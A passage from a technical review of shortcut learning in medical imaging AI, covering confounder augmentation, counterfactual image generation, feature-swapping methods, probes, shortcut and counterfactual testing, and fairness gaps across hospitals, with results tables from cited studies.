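The same experiments show that external accuracy can be a poor measure of shortcut reliance. With randomly placed squares that matched the skin diagnosis perfectly, CutMix reduced the gap from 84 to 12 points, but its AUROC on skin images from another dataset was 53%, slightly below the 56% of ordinary training. With noise as the confounder, rotations and flips left the gap at 100 points, yet external AUROC was 67%, almost the same as for a network trained on clean images. The external images didn't contain the planted noise, so testing on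 them could not detect the network's reliance on it. This external dataset had only 138 images, so the exact values are uncertain.

### Adding the confounder at random

Developers who know the confounder can add it to random training images, so that it no longer predicts the diagnosis. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, tried this on skin photographs, where black frames are more common around malignant lesions and ruler marks around benign ones. During training, they pasted frames or rulers into images at random. To test the classifiers, they inserted the same kind of object into every test image and counted how many predictions switched between benign and malignant. In these tests and a similar one with glasses on faces, augmentation reduced the number of switches by a factor ranging from two to more than fifty, with little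 increase in errors.

Training and testing used different frames, which makes the result more convincing. The range of added objects matters because networks can respond to variants of the same confounder in opposite ways. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) reports that thin frames usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, while large frames did the reverse.

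In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (October 2026), Protserov, Repalo and colleagues found that this approach also reduced reliance on surgical equipment. They studied networks that mark where a surgeon can safely cut during keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Surgeons usually hold their instruments and point the light where it is safe to cut, so the networks can use both as shortcuts. These confounders occur naturally in the training images, and the team measured how predictions changed when the instruments or the light moved.

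The test for the instruments used pairs of real video frames in which the tools had moved but the background had hardly changed. Average agreement between predictions for the two frames was 87.3% with ordinary training and 90.8% when two tools were pasted at random into each training image. Agreement improved in 19 of 23 videos, and in the least consistent video it rose from 67% to 77%. Pasting in black shapes with the outline of a tool barely helped, so covering part of the image cannot explain the improvement.

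To test reliance on light, the team brightened random spots in the training images, then parts of the predicted safe zone in the test images. With ordinary training, brightening the test images switched 5% of the pixels that the network had marked as dangerous to safe. Augmentation reduced the share to 1.5%. This test is easier than the one with real tool movements because training and testing used the same kind of artificial light.

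Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. The images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but the safe zone and the equipment tend to coincide wherever experienced surgeons operate. Protserov and colleagues point out that a model using the shortcut would therefore score well even on a test set from another institution.

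## Making new training examples by recombining disease and confounder features

Developers can paste a ruler or a surgical tool into an image, but they can't paste in a scanner's characteristics or a patient's sex. Disentanglement offers another way to add such confounders. If a model can separate a patient's disease features from the confounder features, it can combine the disease features with a different confounder value. In the scanner example, giving scanner B's features to the 475 diseased patients from scanner A would produce 475 new examples of the rare combination, all with different anatomy, while oversampling can only repeat the 25 real ones.

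Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the digit, and found that a greater variety of unusually coloured examples helped more than showing fewer examples more often. When 5% of the training images had unusual colours but made up only 1% of each batch, accuracy on test images without the correlation was 78%. When 1% of the training images had unusual colours but made up half of each batch, accuracy was 67%.

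### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a patient's scan might have looked with a different value of the confounder. To make one, an encoder turns the image $x$ into a code $z$, which should hold whatever the labels leave out, such as the patient's individual anatomy. The developers keep the diagnosis $y$, change the confounder from $c$ to $\tilde c$, and let a decoder build the new image:

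$$z=\mathrm{enc}(x,y,c),\qquad \tilde x=\mathrm{dec}(z,y,\tilde c)$$

The new image is added to the training set with the original diagnosis. Diffusion and flow-matching models, which generate images by gradually transforming random noise, can also make such images. They run the process backwards from the original image to noise using the original labels, then forwards using the changed labels.

A generator can also swap whole subspaces between images. In *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on roughly 45,000 photographs of healthy retinas. Its latent code had separate subspaces for age, camera and patient identity, with a distance-correlation penalty to keep them independent. The team combined one subspace from one photograph with the other two from another, and the generator produced an image from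 the result.

To check the result, they trained a classifier to sort generated images into three age groups, which it did with 70% accuracy. After they swapped the age subspaces, its predictions matched the new age group in 66% of cases and the original one in 40%, close to the 37% expected by chance, so the age information had moved with the subspace. Swapping the camera subspace sometimes also altered the blood vessels or the optic disc, where many eye diseases show. The generator also rendered thin vessels inaccurately. Müller and colleagues used only images of healthy eyes and did not train a disease classifier, so they did not test whether the method improves diagnosis.

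### Effects on diagnostic classifiers

In *Adversarial counterfactual augmentation*, Xia, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) tested diagnosis on brain MRI from ADNI. In their confounded training set, every Alzheimer's patient was between 60 and 75 years old and every healthy person was between 75 and 90. Rebalancing was impossible because two of the four combinations of diagnosis and age group had no images.

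They first trained a classifier in the ordinary way and selected the 100 images with the largest errors. One generator then made the Alzheimer's patients look older, and another made the healthy people look younger. The method starts from each person's real age and adjusts the target age $a$ to increase the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{a}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(G(x,a)),\,y\big)$$

Here $G(x,a)$ is the image of patient $x$ at age $a$. The classifier then trains on the real and generated images together, and the cycle repeats. The table gives accuracy by age group. Just Train Twice, one of the comparison methods, repeats the training images that a first classifier got wrong.

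| Training | Healthy, 60–75 | Healthy, 75–90 | Alzheimer's, 60–75 | Alzheimer's, 75–90 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.9% | 81.6% | 95.1% | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 50.5% | 88.4% | 85.5% | 40.7% | 67.9% |
| Counterfactuals, random ages | 60.7% | 85.3% | 81.1% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Counterfactuals, adversarial ages | 73.1% | 83.4% | 81.5% | 75.8% | 79.0% |

The counterfactuals greatly improved accuracy on the two missing combinations. But Xia and colleagues had trained the generators on the original ADNI training set, which was not confounded in this way and so included young healthy brains and old brains with Alzheimer's disease. A hospital whose own data lacked these combinations would need a generator trained on data from elsewhere. Even with the counterfactuals, accuracy stayed well below the 88.4% that ordinary training reached on the original data.

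Adding generated images can also make a classifier less accurate. On the original data, adding counterfactuals of randomly chosen patients at random ages lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 87.0%, while the adversarial method raised it to 91.1%. When the team trained the generator itself against the classifier, instead of only adjusting the age, the images became unrealistic and accuracy fell to 81.6%.

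Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested the harder case, in which the generator learns from the confounded data. They made sex predict pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays and generated one image for each real one, with the correlation reversed. Age and lung volume are also related to effusion, so they compared three ways of handling the other variables when changing one. The first keeps the others fixed, the second updates them according to their statistical associations, and the third updates only those that the changed variable affects in an assumed causal graph. The table gives AUROC on test images without the added correlation.

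| Confounding strength | Real images only | Others fixed | Statistical | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 91.4% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| 90% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| 95% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

At 95% bias, the best version recovered only 2.5 of the 9.6 points lost to confounding. Under perfect confounding, AUROC was 50.3% with real images only and 52.7% with causal counterfactuals, so both classifiers were practically useless. At 90% bias, two of the three versions did slightly worse than real images alone, although Ibrahim and colleagues write that synthetic images help at all bias levels. They did not compare the method with rebalancing.

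The gains were larger when only 10% of the images had labels. In that setting, causal counterfactuals raised AUROC from 75.5% to 79.7% at 95% confounding strength. But they also raised it from 85.7% to 87.9% when there was no correlation to remove, so about half of the gain may come from having more training images.

Xing and colleagues had much more success, cutting the share of predictions that changed with the direction of the X-ray beam from 59% to 12%. They pretrained their generator on CheXpert before adapting it to X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. With 5% of the new dataset, the adapted generator switched the apparent beam direction in 99% of images, compared with 68% for one trained from scratch. Training on a second dataset, with its own mix of beam directions and effusions, may also have helped. The three studies differ in too many ways to be sure of this, but the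 two with large effects both used generators trained on data beyond the confounded training set.

*PRISM* (2025) used a diffusion model to erase medical devices from chest X-rays in which devices and effusion were correlated. The original classifier still detected a device after its removal, whereas one retrained with counterfactuals correctly detected none. This is only indirect evidence about diagnosing effusion.

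Developers can also change the disease while leaving the confounder unchanged. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) adds healthy versions of mammograms to the training data. Ideally, the healthy version keeps the appearance of the original machine and breast, so the two images differ only in the lesion. The study reports consistent gains in sensitivity over standard augmentation, especially at a specificity of 80%. *RoentMod* (2025) instead adds a finding to a real chest X-ray. It is meant for models that infer one disease from the presence of another that often occurs with it.

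### When the generator changes the disease too

The main danger is that a generator trained on confounded data will change the disease along with the confounder. In the scanner example, a generator given only scanner labels could learn that changing an image from scanner A to scanner B includes removing signs of disease. The altered image would still be labeled "diseased", so the classifier would learn from a wrong label. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), which uses counterfactuals to test classifiers, trains its generator without disease labels. This approach is safer when scanner and disease are unrelated than when they are confounded.

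A generator that is given the diagnosis can, in principle, hold the disease fixed. But it has only 25 examples of the disease on scanner B to learn from, and none under perfect confounding. A confounder may also affect the same anatomy as the disease. Xia and colleagues assume that changing a patient's apparent age leaves the diagnosis unchanged, yet normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease both shrink the brain.

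Researchers commonly check a generator in three ways, all of which Xing and colleagues use:

- **Composition:** encoding and decoding an image without changing any label should return the same image.
- **Reversibility:** changing a label and then changing it back should also return the original.
- **Effectiveness:** separate classifiers should find that the intended attribute has changed and the others have not.

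The first two can miss the main danger, because a generator that removed the disease when converting an image to scanner B's style and restored it when converting the image back would pass both. The third can detect this if the classifier it uses does not itself rely on the confounder. Xing and colleagues therefore trained separate effusion classifiers for the two beam directions.

After edits that switched the beam direction, the classifiers' predictions matched the original effusion label in only 73% of images, compared with 83% after edits that changed age. The classifiers make many mistakes, with AUROCs of 81–86% on this dataset, so most of the mismatches may come from their errors rather than from the edits. The ten-point difference still suggests that some edits altered the signs of effusion. In another test, six classifiers were used to evaluate the same attempts to add or remove an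 effusion, and their estimates of the success rate ranged from 32% to 47%. They ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so this check is better for comparing generators than for deciding whether one is safe to use.

Generators can also make unintended changes. When Xing and colleagues used a general image generator with text prompts to edit effusions, the patient's apparent sex stayed the same in only 68% of images, compared with 98% for a version of their own method. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, changing lung size reversed the apparent effusion status about 30% of the time, even with the causal method. Their statistical method weakened one confounder but strengthened another by linking age to the edited disease, producing mostly older diseased patients and younger healthy ones. The causal method avoided this, but it depends on a correct causal graph. On coloured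 digits, reversing the assumed causal directions made it perform like the worse of the other two methods in each test.

Generated images often contain faint traces of the generator, so even a perfect edit of the anatomy might not stop a network from relying on the confounder. If developers made a counterfactual of all 1,000 images in the scanner example, each combination would have 500 images, but on scanner B, 475 of the 500 diseased images would be generated and 475 of the 500 healthy ones would be real. A network that detected the traces could still use the scanner by learning that real images from scanner B are usually healthy. This might partly explain the small gains that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Developers could remove this cue by passing the real images through the generator without changing their labels and training on the results instead.

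### Swapping features inside the classifier

Lee and colleagues swap features inside the classifier without generating images, so they need no decoder, but nobody can inspect the new examples. Their network has two encoders, one for features of the class itself, $z_y$, and one for confounder features, $z_c$. Each encoder has its own final layer, which predicts the class from both sets of features, but that layer's loss does not update the other encoder.

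The method needs no confounder labels. The confounder branch uses a loss that emphasises images it already classifies well, so it tends to learn whatever is easiest. The other branch then concentrates on images that the confounder branch gets wrong, by giving each image the weight

$$W=\frac{\mathcal{L}_c}{\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_y},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ and $\mathcal{L}_y$ are the two branches' losses on that image. Suppose the class branch gives the right answer a probability of 70%. If the confounder branch gives it 95%, the weight is 0.13. If the confounder branch gives it only 5%, as it might for a diseased patient from scanner B, the weight is 0.89.

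After 10,000 training steps, the method starts to shuffle $z_c$ among the images in each batch. The class branch must still predict the label of the image that supplied $z_y$, and the confounder branch must predict the label of the image that supplied $z_c$. On coloured digits, with 1% of them in unusual colours, accuracy on images without the correlation between colour and digit was 52% after ordinary training, 74% with the two branches alone and 82% with delayed shuffling. Shuffling from the beginning gave only 72%, because the features were not yet separate enough to recombine.

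The gains were smaller on photographs of faces. The task was to tell young people from old, and sex correctly predicted age group in 99.5% of training images. Accuracy on the rare combinations of age and sex rose from 57% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Lee and colleagues did not test medical images.

*CROCODILE* (Carloni, Tsaftaris and Colantonio, 2024) applies a related idea to chest X-rays. One branch of its network predicts diseases and another predicts which dataset an image came from, so the method requires dataset labels. An attention mechanism divides each branch's features into relevant and irrelevant ones. The method shuffles the irrelevant features among the images in a batch, adds them to the relevant ones and trains the network to predict the correct label from the result. Other losses link the two branches, and one more encodes medical knowledge about how the findings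 cause one another.

They trained on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest and tested on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight findings and the "no finding" label. The middle row shows an earlier method that shuffles features but has no dataset branch or medical knowledge.

| Method | Training datasets, held-out images | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 64.7% |
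| Shuffling in the disease branch only | 84.1% | 75.4% |
| CROCODILE | 83.9% | 76.1% |

CROCODILE did best on the external dataset, MIMIC-CXR, but beat the earlier method by only 0.7 points. Both methods beat the ordinary network by about 11 points on familiar and unfamiliar datasets alike. Less reliance on shortcuts should have helped mainly on MIMIC-CXR, so most of the gain probably reflects a better network or easier training. Carloni and colleagues see a necessary trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and robustness, but they base this on differences of less than a point.

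Another problem is that the disease branch trains its irrelevant features to give every diagnosis the same probability, even though a strong confounder predicts the diagnosis. This loss therefore pushes the confounder out of the features that the network shuffles, possibly into those it treats as relevant. The links to the dataset branch are meant to counteract this, but they can do so only for confounders that differ between datasets.

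### Training without confounder labels

Methods that need no confounder labels are attractive because developers often don't know what the confounder is. Lee and colleagues' method relies on the network learning the confounder before the disease. That is plausible for an easy confounder, such as magnet strength in the breast MRI experiment, but less plausible when the confounder is subtle and the disease is obvious, such as a large effusion. The branch meant to learn the confounder would then learn the disease, and the images it got wrong would be mild cases and wrongly labelled ones. The method would emphasise those images and shuffle the real signs of disease as if they were a confounder.

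Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, criticise the assumption that simple features are spurious, because it would fail on the coloured digits if the task were to name the colour. Their method averages each class's features in an ordinarily trained network and finds the images that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. If the confounder dominates the network's representation, these images should be the rare combinations of disease and confounder, such as diseased patients from scanner B.

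The method then averages the features of the common and rare groups with equal weight to estimate the class's centre in balanced data. It learns to rescale and shift image features towards this centre, and retrains the final layer on equal numbers of examples from the two groups.

A simplified model shows when the grouping works. Let the disease contribute $+1$ or $-1$ to one feature and the confounder $+B$ or $-B$ to another, with confounding strength $\rho$. The rare combinations lie closer to the wrong class only if

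$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1.$$

At 95% confounding strength, $B$ must exceed 1.05, so the confounder must be slightly stronger than the disease. At 75%, $B$ must exceed 1.41. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for weaker biases. Real disease signs also vary, so an image near the wrong average may show a mild case.

The method was tested on CheXpert X-rays labelled ill or not ill. Of the methods compared, only GroupDRO needs group labels. It gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

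| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 31.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 60.4% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 81.9% | 70.2% |
| GroupDRO | 78.9% | 74.5% |

The clustering method came within about four points of GroupDRO in worst-group accuracy and had higher average accuracy. Just Train Twice helped much more here than in the Alzheimer's experiment, where some combinations were missing from the training set, so it had no examples of them to repeat.

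Heat maps suggest that the ordinary network based its predictions on medical devices and the corrected one on clinically relevant areas. Worst-group accuracy is weaker evidence that a model relies less on shortcuts, because it can also rise when the model predicts the less common label more often. Measuring how predictions change when a device is added to or removed from an image would distinguish between the two explanations.

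## How to test whether a model still uses the confounder

A representation can encode a patient's sex even when the disease prediction doesn't depend on it. Suppose the representation has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the final layer scores disease by their sum. Suppose also that a man's $h_1$ is 1 higher and his $h_2$ is 1 lower than those of a woman with the same disease signs. The sum is the same for both, so sex doesn't affect the prediction, but the difference $h_1-h_2$ could identify sex almost perfectly.

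Evidence that a model encodes the confounder is therefore not evidence that the model uses it. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a paper on microscope images of tissue, adds that a performance gap between groups does not prove use either.

### Training and reading a probe

Researchers probe a disease classifier by freezing its encoder, training a new final layer to predict the confounder, and measuring that layer's accuracy on held-out patients.

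In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tried this on four encoders with the same architecture. Two were trained to detect disease in CheXpert X-rays, one on all patients and one on White patients only. The third was trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and the fourth had random weights. The table gives the probes' AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the others.

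| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 78% | 80% | 78% |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| Everyday photographs | 77% | 79% | 78% |
| Random weights | 70% | 75% | 67% |

The encoder trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, but its probe did as well as the others. For sex, the team replaced the encoder trained on White patients with one trained on male patients, and all three trained encoders gave AUROCs above 90%. A high score may therefore show only that X-rays contain the information and that general image features preserve it. Researchers who report a probe result should also give the score for an untrained or non-medical encoder.

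A linear probe misses a scanner code that can be read only from a combination of two numbers, as in the earlier example, and any probe can fail if it is trained on too few images. Glocker and colleagues therefore overstate the probe's sensitivity when they compare it to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. A result at chance is reassuring only if the probe is at least as flexible as the disease head and was trained on plenty of data.

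### Resampling, multitask learning and inspection

Probes could not show whether the models used race, so Glocker and colleagues also compared the models' errors across racial groups. They set each model's decision threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. For the label "no finding", where a false positive means calling a sick patient healthy, the rate for Black patients was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR. They then resampled the test images so that the groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same disease rates. The rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, so most of the excess over 20% came from the make-up of the test sets.

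On the resampled CheXpert images, the model still detected a smaller share of pleural effusions in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%). To find out whether race played a part, the team trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUROC for disease was about the same as the first model's, which suggests that sex and race add little useful information. The AUROC would also stay the same if the first model already used sex and race fully, but that model encoded them less strongly than the multitask network. Probes on the first model scored about 17 points lower for race and 7 points lower for sex.

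The team also plotted the directions in which the representations varied most. In the multitask network, sex separated along the first direction, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. In the ordinary network, disease separated along the first, and neither sex nor race formed a visible pattern. Statistical tests still found that the effusion scores of Black patients differed from those of other groups. Glocker and colleagues conclude that they have no strong evidence that the models use race, and warn that their plots could miss weak links. The plots also would not show a direction in which the representations vary little, even though the final layer can give such a direction a large weight.

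A classifier's error rates often differ between patient groups even when its AUROC does not. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on patients from two hospitals. No classifier had a significant racial gap in AUROC within either hospital, but the gap in false positive rates was significant for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other, with medians of 12 and 6 percentage points. The same pattern appeared with a randomly initialised encoder. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining.

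However, equal AUROCs don't rule out a shortcut. If a model added the same amount to the score of every patient in one group, the ranking within that group would stay the same and only the error rates would change. A real difference in how sick the groups are could have the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change something and see what happens.

### Shortcut testing

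*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) varies how strongly a network encodes an attribute, such as age, and checks whether unfairness changes with it. The method adds a head that predicts the attribute and multiplies the head's gradient by a chosen factor before it reaches the encoder. A positive factor makes the encoder represent age more strongly, and a negative factor (gradient reversal) makes it represent age less strongly.

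In the main experiment, the networks detected pleural effusion in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. The team trained 125 models, using 25 factors with five random seeds each. They measured how strongly the models encoded age by the average error of a probe that predicted it. The error was 11.9 years for ordinary models. A network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, and always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years. The 125 models covered the range between these two limits.

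One way to measure unfairness is to fit two logistic curves to a model's yes-or-no predictions as a function of age, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. The average of the two curves' absolute slopes, $s$, is zero if sensitivity and false positive rate show no trend with age. Otherwise, performance changes by a factor of roughly $e^{10s}$ per decade of life, so $s=0.02$ means a change of about 22%.

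The team then calculated the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the models. A clear correlation suggests a shortcut. This test also works for attributes with a legitimate link to the disease, because Brown and colleagues count an effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without improving its performance much. In the table, a positive correlation means models with stronger encoding were less fair.

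| Task and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

In the original data, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The team selectively dropped images to widen the difference to 11 years in the biased version, and removed the difference in the balanced version. The correlation rose in the biased version and fell in the balanced one, as it should if the test works.

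The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that how well a model encodes age is a poor guide to how much it relies on age. Among models whose age probes were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced and by 47% when they were biased. These models encoded age about equally well, but age was much help in fitting the training data only when those data were biased.

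The acne result comes from a classifier for photographs of skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, the model encoded age well, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Changing the encoding of age did not reliably change this unfairness, so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut based on age is not the main cause, although the other findings suggest one. Acne may look different in older patients, for instance, or the training set may contain too few older patients with acne.

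This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation is 0.18 for acne and 0.22 for the original effusion data, where it counted as a shortcut. The p-values also depend on the number of models, so training more models could make a weak correlation significant. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, the method tests whether shortcut learning is present in a training setup, not how strong it is. It also needs a wide range of encoding strengths and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably.

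### Counterfactual testing

A counterfactual test is more direct. Researchers change the confounder for a given patient, in the image or in the representation, and measure how much the prediction changes.

In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to remove one attribute at a time from the representation in the classifier's penultimate layer. They used brain MRIs of 426 people with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy people from nine sites. Several of them had already asked, with Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, whether the disease classifier was "a secret site classifier".

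Removing site lowered the AUROC for Parkinson's disease from 74% to 65%, so more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing depended on site. Removing sex changed the AUROC by only 0.4 points. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier used site as a shortcut and did not use sex.

The conclusion about site is convincing if the generative model removed only site information. The conclusion about sex is less secure, because a model can use an attribute with little effect on its overall AUROC. Suppose a classifier would reach an AUROC of 74% using disease signs alone, but also scores men 0.4 standard deviations higher than women with the same signs. If sex is unrelated to the diagnosis in the test set, removing this effect changes the AUROC by only 0.4 percentage points. Yet at a threshold where the overall false positive rate is 20%, the rate would be about 25% for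 men and 14% for women.

An inverted test set is much better at revealing that a model uses the confounder. If sex agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, the same classifier would have an AUROC of 81% on data like the training set and 65% on the inverted set.

Counting changed predictions also avoids the problem. Xing and colleagues did this with X-rays by switching the apparent direction of the beam, and the share of changed predictions rose with confounding strength. As a control, they flipped the original images, moved them slightly and altered their brightness or contrast, none of which changes the beam direction. The effect of these changes stayed flat as confounding increased, so the biased classifiers had not become more sensitive to every kind of alteration.

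Even at the lowest confounding strength, changing the beam direction changed 11% of predictions. Some of these changes may be generator errors, while others may reflect real reliance on the beam direction, because effusions were still nearly twice as common with one direction as with the other (18% against 10%). The generator also did not fully separate beam direction from anatomy. A linear probe could still identify the original direction, with an AUROC of 97%, from the code that is supposed to contain everything else.

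A counterfactual test also needs to be validated. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which edits objects such as pacemakers and chest drains, proposes training several classifiers on data with different amounts of bias. If the edits affect the more biased classifiers more strongly, the test is measuring reliance on the confounder.

Comparing heat maps is an easier check because it needs no generator. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares maps of the image regions that matter for predicting disease with those that matter for predicting sex. The correlations between the maps changed with the strength of the association between disease and sex in the training data, and could be used to tell shortcuts in one place from those spread over the image. But disease and sex can show in the same part of the body, so overlapping maps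 are weaker evidence that a model uses the confounder than a prediction that changes when the confounder is changed.

### Encoding and linear use in foundation models

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks, often with a frozen encoder and a new final layer. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six such models on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They compared the models' encoding of 24 patient attributes with their use of those attributes to predict ten X-ray findings.

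For each attribute $a$, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the representation $h$ from $a$, and subtracted the prediction:

$$\tilde h = h-\hat h(a)$$

They then trained a new linear classifier for each finding on $\tilde h$ and measured how much its AUROC fell. For a yes-or-no attribute such as sex, the subtraction gives both groups nearly the same average representation, so a linear classifier can hardly score one group higher than the other on average. The table gives the results for three attributes, averaged over models and findings.

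| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.2% | less than 0.1 points |
| Race (Black or White) | 83% | 0.15 points |
| Heart failure | 77.4% | 1.8 points |

The models encoded sex best and heart failure worst, but removing information about heart failure reduced performance the most. The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding, measured by the logarithm of the odds ratio, explained 51% of the variation in the performance losses. Encoding strength explained less than 1% more. This fits the rule given at the start, that training favours a confounder only if it helps to predict the label. A model that uses heart failure is not necessarily taking a shortcut, because heart failure often causes fluid in the lungs.

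Removing race did little to improve fairness. The average AUROC gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups was 7.1 points before removal and 7.0 after. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences between groups in how findings appear and how common they are, and from chance variation in the smaller groups. Chance probably matters a lot, because when AUROC was averaged over all models and findings, the groups were within two points of each other.

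The study measures only linear use. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recover sex from the representation with an AUROC of 97% and race with an AUROC of 91%. A nonlinear disease head, or an encoder that developers train further for their own task, might use this information. The study also reports losses as changes in AUROC, which can be small even when an attribute shifts the scores of a whole group.

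### Many detectors at once

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with more than 20 detectors, including probes, clustering and fairness measures. The paper benchmarks 13 detectors that need only the representations and labels. Its premise is that agreement among different methods is more reliable than any single method.

In calibration on artificial data, three of the detectors raised an alarm every time, even when the data contained no shortcut, so raw counts of alarms can mislead. Requiring at least seven of twelve detectors to agree removed the false alarms.

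On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the encoder. Three of the detectors always raise an alarm, and without them the count was three to five out of ten. On MIMIC-CXR, the count without those three was two or three out of ten for sex and two for race. Cajas and colleagues call the agreement moderate. Even with the three included, the MIMIC-CXR counts were five or six, below the threshold that had prevented false alarms on artificial data.

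In the benchmark by Cajas and colleagues, linear probes detected sex but missed race, while some other detectors flagged both. Cajas and colleagues infer that the representations encode race in a weaker or nonlinear form, which linear probes overlook. That may be partly right, but Kim and colleagues detected race with linear probes on X-rays from the same hospital, with an average AUROC of 83%. They had about 182,000 images, whereas the benchmark had about 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR and merged all non-White patients into one group. Too little data or a strict threshold could explain the missed detections just as well.

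Most of these detectors test whether the model's representation encodes the attribute, so their agreement is mainly evidence of encoding. Cajas and colleagues say that a positive result is a sign of potential risk that needs further investigation, but does not establish that the model relies on the attribute.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose developers have trained a classifier on the scanner example, with 95% confounding strength and one of the methods meant to prevent the shortcut. They then run three kinds of test, with these hypothetical results:

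| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe for the scanner | AUROC 96%, against 93% with an untrained encoder |
| Disease AUROC on the original, balanced and inverted test sets | 81%, 80% and 80% |
| Generator switches the scanner | 12% of predictions change, half in each direction |
| Generator rebuilds the image without switching the scanner | 2% of predictions change |

The probe shows that the representation encodes the scanner, but not that the current classifier uses it, especially since an untrained encoder encodes the scanner almost as well. Training a new final layer on confounded data could still bring the shortcut back.

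The inverted test is good evidence against a scanner effect that shifts all scores in the same direction. In the example with men and women, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations produced a drop of 16 points between the original and inverted sets, while the drop here is one point. A small effect remains possible, because with 200 diseased and 200 healthy patients in the inverted set, the standard error of an AUROC of 80% is about 2 points.

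The counterfactual result can still be right, because changes in opposite directions can cancel in the AUROC. Only 2% of predictions change when the generator rebuilds the image, so rebuilding errors explain little of the 12%. The classifier may respond to the scanner differently in different patients. For example, a sharper image might make a real nodule easier to detect in one patient and make a blood vessel look like a nodule in another. Alternatively, the generator may add or remove signs of disease when it switches the scanner.

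Suppose instead that nearly all changed predictions had become positive when the generator switched images to scanner A, and negative when it switched them to scanner B. A classifier that relied on the scanner in this way should have done worse on the inverted set, but this one did not. The most likely cause would then be the generator, which may have learned from the confounded images to associate scanner A with the disease.

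The developers can therefore claim that their classifier gains little or nothing from the training correlation, but not that it would give a patient the same answer whichever scanner was used. To test that, they could scan some patients on both scanners, or do the same with specimens, as Ryu and colleagues did with tissue slides.

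## Performance and fairness at new hospitals

A method that makes a classifier rely less on shortcuts when tested on the developers' own data may not do so at another hospital, where patients, scanners and disease rates differ. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers. They treated age, race and sex as confounders and measured both diagnostic performance and the fairness gap.

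### The fairness gap

The fairness gap is the difference in error rate between two groups of patients. Yang and colleagues counted the errors most likely to leave a sick patient untreated. For a disease, that means a missed case, so the gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$\Delta=P(\hat y=0\mid y=1,a)-P(\hat y=0\mid y=1,b),$$

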